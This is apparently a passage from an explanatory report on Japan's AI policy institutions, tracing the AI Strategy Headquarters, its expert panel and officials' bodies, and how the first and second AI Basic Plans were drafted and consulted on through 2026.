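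Below the council is a working-level group (幹事会). According to the draft decision creating it, the secretariat's director-general chairs the group, and its members are mostly division heads and officials of similar rank. They are junior to the council's members, but the group has 41 seats, only one fewer than the council. In 2025, only four of the 40 ordinary members had AI in their job titles: two at the Digital Agency and one each at the communications and industry ministries. Most of the others dealt with general planning, information management, cybersecurity or technology.

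The choice of officials also leaves a gap on employment, although the use of AI in recruitment was among the government's first inquiries. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare is responsible for employment, but its council member handles the pharmaceutical industry and medical information, and its member of the working-level group handles medical research. The chairs can invite other officials, so labour specialists may have taken part when employment came up.

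The secretariat prepared an amendment for the Headquarters' second meeting that would expand the council to include a regulatory reform official and the head of the industry ministry's trade and economic security bureau.

The lines of responsibility are as follows:

- **Cabinet:** adopts the AI Basic Plan.
  - **AI Strategy Headquarters** (head: the Prime Minister): drafts the plan and coordinates AI policy.
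    - **Expert panel** (chair: Yutaka Matsuo): advises the Headquarters.
    - **Officials' council** (chair: the Minister for AI Strategy): coordinates the ministries for the Headquarters.
      - **Working-level group** (chair: the secretariat's director-general): prepares the council's work.

The Cabinet Office's secretariat serves the Headquarters and all three bodies below it. Hamano and Tetsuro Fukunaga, the director-general, attended both the ministers' meeting and the panel's first session, and their posts also gave them leading roles on the officials' council. This put them in a better position than any minister except Kiuchi to carry proposals between these bodies.

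## The change of prime minister and the first national AI plans

When Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba as Prime Minister in October 2025, she also became head of the Headquarters, and its membership changed automatically with the Cabinet. Minoru Kihara, the new Chief Cabinet Secretary, and Kimi Onoda, the new Minister for AI Strategy, became its deputy heads. Onoda's other portfolios included economic security, science and technology, space and intellectual property. Kiuchi lost the AI post but stayed on as an ordinary member because he was now minister for growth strategy and for economic and fiscal policy.

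The specialists and officials below the ministers stayed. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the expert panel's second meeting, on 4 November, all 16 founding members took part, Matsuo was still chair, and Hamano and Fukunaga still led the secretariat. Onoda therefore took over an unfinished plan and the team working on it. She told the panel that she wanted to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up while Takaichi was minister for science and technology policy.

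### From outline to Cabinet decision

The first AI Basic Plan began as a one-page draft outline, which the ministers received on 12 September with a timetable ending in a Cabinet decision by the end of the year. The Cabinet Office's background slides described not using AI as "the greatest risk". They showed that private AI investment in Japan had risen to about $0.9 billion in 2024, but the country had slipped two places to fourteenth in the world.

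The expert panel made its first comments on 19 September. At its second meeting, the ministries explained what they were doing under each heading, and the members then spent much of their time discussing numerical targets. Mori suggested making 90% of working documents readable by AI within two years. Ema feared that targets for AI use would lead organisations to adopt it for show, and preferred counting useful examples. Fukuoka wanted indicators that the government could revise without an argument about blame. Fukunaga promised to look for a balance.

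The Headquarters considered a longer outline at its second meeting, probably held between 4 and 21 November. The Cabinet Office's outline and the draft amendment on the officials' council from that meeting are undated, but a public consultation on the outline opened on 21 November. The consultation closed on 27 November. It drew 603 comments on the plan and 352 on the AI guidelines, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the panel's third meeting.

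The secretariat had written a full draft by that meeting, on 5 December. Eleven members attended and left the final wording to Matsuo. The Headquarters approved the draft unchanged on 19 December. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) confirms that the Cabinet adopted it on 23 December.

The Headquarters' third meeting lasted ten minutes, from 10:20 to 10:30. The Cabinet Office's summary contains 13 statements and Takaichi's closing remarks. Reading them aloud at an ordinary pace would take well over ten minutes, so some speakers probably shortened their statements or submitted them in writing. Some statements repeated points from September. Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi described AI as decisive in battle, as Nakatani had, and the new chair of the National Public Safety Commission described the same police uses of AI as his predecessor. Their officials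 had probably updated the September drafts.

The ministers adopted the AI guidelines at the same meeting. The Act requires a Cabinet decision only for the plan, so the guidelines were final that day. The secretariat had invited a second round of comments on the full text of the guidelines from 5 to 11 December, which left eight days to consider the replies before the meeting.

### What changed in the text

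Several additions to the plan have a likely origin in the records. The final wording below comes from passages the secretariat quoted in the Cabinet Office's April 2026 paper on revising the plan.

| Addition | First appears in | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for individual dignity | November outline | Ema's request to the panel on 19 September |
| Excessive dependence on AI as a risk | November outline | Harayama's request to the panel on 4 November |
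| AI as the core of "crisis-management investment" and "growth investment" | November outline | Takaichi's economic programme |
| Doubling the AI Safety Institute's staff | Final plan | Panel members' comparisons with other countries |
| Advice services on infringement of intellectual property by generative AI | Final plan | Possibly the public comments |

The September version was so short that a missing word in it proves little. The change on the AI Safety Institute is easier to follow. Both outlines promised only to strengthen the institute "fundamentally". On 4 November, Ikegai asked for targets based on the budgets and staff of similar bodies in the United States and Europe, and Akiko Murakami, the institute's head, said that it was weaker than its British counterpart. On 5 December she called for a doubling. The final plan commits the government to roughly doubling the staff "immediately",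 with the size of the British institute as the benchmark. Murakami may have been responding to a figure already in the secretariat's draft, so the number could have come from officials, but the comparison with other countries came up first in the panel.

The investment language came from the change of prime minister. Onoda told the panel on 4 November that drawing public and private money into trustworthy AI was exactly the "crisis-management investment" that Takaichi's government was promoting. Ishiba's four directions still became the plan's four main policies, and they are also in the second plan.

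The government kept the slogan "counter-offensive" (反転攻勢) even though two panel members, Ema and Harayama, objected to it. Ema thought foreigners might misunderstand it, and Harayama thought it made Japan look as if it was catching up. But the government did change other wording. The November outline had urged society to "try using AI", while the final text urged it to use "trustworthy AI", which was closer to the tone Ema had recommended. The English version of the second plan translates the slogan as the milder "recovery push".

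### The working groups and the second plan

Takaichi gave the ministers instructions as soon as they approved the first plan. She asked for a staff of 200 at the AI Safety Institute, "on a par with Britain", and for more than 100,000 government employees to have access to Gennai, the government's own generative AI service, from May 2026. She also promised to invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI measures. She told Onoda to expand the plan by the summer, with investment targets, reforms to rules and institutions, training and a data strategy.

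The expert panel had agreed on 4 November to Matsuo's proposal for six working groups, so that work could continue once the first plan was finished. Five groups met about 18 times between 2 February and 30 March 2026, according to the April paper. They covered industry, rules and institutions, training, human abilities, and carrying out the plan. The last group handled both data and the AI Safety Institute.

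The industry group had the clearest influence on the second plan. Some members doubted that Japan could beat countries that were several years ahead and had far larger budgets at building general-purpose models. The group instead recommended "vertical AI", which combines data, a model and an application for one field, such as logistics or medicine. Using vertical AI at work would produce data for physical AI, where Japan could draw on its factories and its skill in robotics. The government centred the second plan on these two kinds of AI.

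The group on rules and institutions proposed that the Headquarters set the general direction of reform and ask ministries to check their own rules and report back on improvements. One member also thought the Headquarters could help prevent ministries from regulating the same thing twice. These tasks would make fuller use of its duty to coordinate than approving finished texts does. The secretariat would have to do nearly all of the work because the ministers meet so briefly.

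The secretariat took the groups' findings to the working-level group of officials on 7 April and to the panel of outside experts on 9 April. The Headquarters considered a draft of the second plan at its fourth meeting. The Cabinet Office's paper for that meeting is undated, but a draft with the same title went out for comment on 19 June, so the ministers probably met on or shortly before that day.

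The panel discussed the revised draft on 26 June. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, Onoda said the government expected public and private investment of more than ¥100 trillion in AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040. Kawahara thought the government's own budget could do little more than "sow seeds", since one company developing self-driving cars might invest trillions of yen over ten years.

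Members also pressed for a strategy covering every layer of the technology, from chips to applications. The June draft had promised greater autonomy in computing resources, data platforms and applications for sensitive fields such as defence. The final version adds models to that list and extends autonomy to "the entire ecosystem from minerals to software". These changes fit the members' argument, but the records do not show who wrote them.

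The Headquarters approved the second plan at its fifth meeting, on 10 July, and also discussed an interim report on strategies for vertical AI in particular fields. The Cabinet's version, dated 14 July, gives the number of government employees using Gennai as 180,000, well above Takaichi's target. But according to the plan, the gap between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025.

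### Five days for public comment

The consultation on the second plan ran from Friday 19 June to Tuesday 23 June, which gave companies three working days to reply. In its comments on the draft, the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, accepted that the law did not require a consultation, but said less than a week was far too short for a policy with such wide effects and asked for about a month. It had made the same request in its November 2025 submission, when the period was roughly a week.

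About 9,000 comments still arrived. Fukuoka suspected that AI bots had sent many of them and wanted technical measures against mass submissions. Yosuke Okada thought most asked for clearer wording or raised practical points. Ema pointed to worries about human rights and the environment, and called on the government to talk more openly with citizens.

The secretariat presented its revised draft three days after the deadline. Even if bots wrote a large share of the comments, officials had very little time to find and consider the serious ones. In her closing remarks to the panel, Onoda thanked people for commenting and said the government would finish the plan in early July, but she did not address the complaint about time. The second plan's section on future revisions commits the government to hearing experts and other stakeholders through the panel but sets no minimum period for public comment.

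The association's criticism is fair. Takaichi had asked only for a new version by the summer, and a month's consultation from 19 June would have ended in mid-July, leaving time for a decision in August. The government can answer that it revises the plan every year, so companies will soon have another chance to comment, but that is less persuasive after two short consultations in eight months.

### Reviewing the Act and strengthening the secretariat

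At the July meeting, Takaichi said the government would review the AI Act and related rules so that it could evaluate high-performance AI. She also promised a government structure for AI that could match those of other countries and use outside technical specialists, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

The panel had raised both subjects. On 26 June, Matsuo announced a new working group on AI rules, citing growing risks from AI and to cybersecurity. This group probably proposed the safety duties and orders backed by penalties in November. On the review, the Japan Association of New Economy instead asked the government to rely mainly on self-regulation and to reduce the liability of companies that follow the guidelines, arguing that they would otherwise have little incentive to comply.

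Members had disagreed about how to strengthen the government's AI work. In December, Kawahara had called for a specialised organisation inside government to monitor AI and act as a think tank. Murakami had opposed creating new organisations while specialists were scarce, and preferred to give the AI Safety Institute a clearer role. By June, Ema and Matsuo were asking for a stronger AI policy office. Ema said its small team had to deal with, among other things, the EU, developing countries and the ratification of an AI treaty.

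In the second plan, the government promises to strengthen the Headquarters' secretariat and to set up a council of industry, universities and government. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party wanted wider changes. In May, its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) called for Japan to become an "AI-driven" state and for the debate to move from how strict rules should be to how to design trust.

### The council of October 2026

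Kihara chaired the first meeting of the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council on 22 October 2026. He set three priorities for an interim report by the end of the year: a concrete picture of how AI would be used in government, industry and daily life in 2030, principles for AI and digital reform, and faster adoption. Stronger AI governance would follow in the new year and lead to revisions of "related plans".

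The Prime Minister's Office's record of the meeting does not mention the Headquarters. Kihara presented the work as a response to instructions that Takaichi had given on 1 October at another body, the Japan Growth Strategy Council. The Headquarters' own planning had placed part of the reform work elsewhere. The June draft of the second plan, as quoted by the Japan Association of New Economy, assigned a fundamental review of laws, guidelines and operating rules, led by the Cabinet Secretariat, to the digital reform council, which the new council replaced.

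The draft treated the AI Act separately and assigned its review to the Cabinet Office. In October, Kihara gave a minister named Furukawa that review, the further strengthening of the AI Safety Institute, and much of the council's other work. Onoda, then minister for AI, had promised in June to review the Act, so Furukawa had probably taken over the AI post by October. However, the record doesn't give Furukawa's title, and the tasks include digital policy as well as AI.

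The two bodies appear to work side by side, with the Prime Minister and the Chief Cabinet Secretary as the main link between them. The council has taken on much of the detailed work of reform, but it cannot legally replace the Headquarters. Any of its governance proposals that require changes to the AI Basic Plan will still have to go through the Headquarters.
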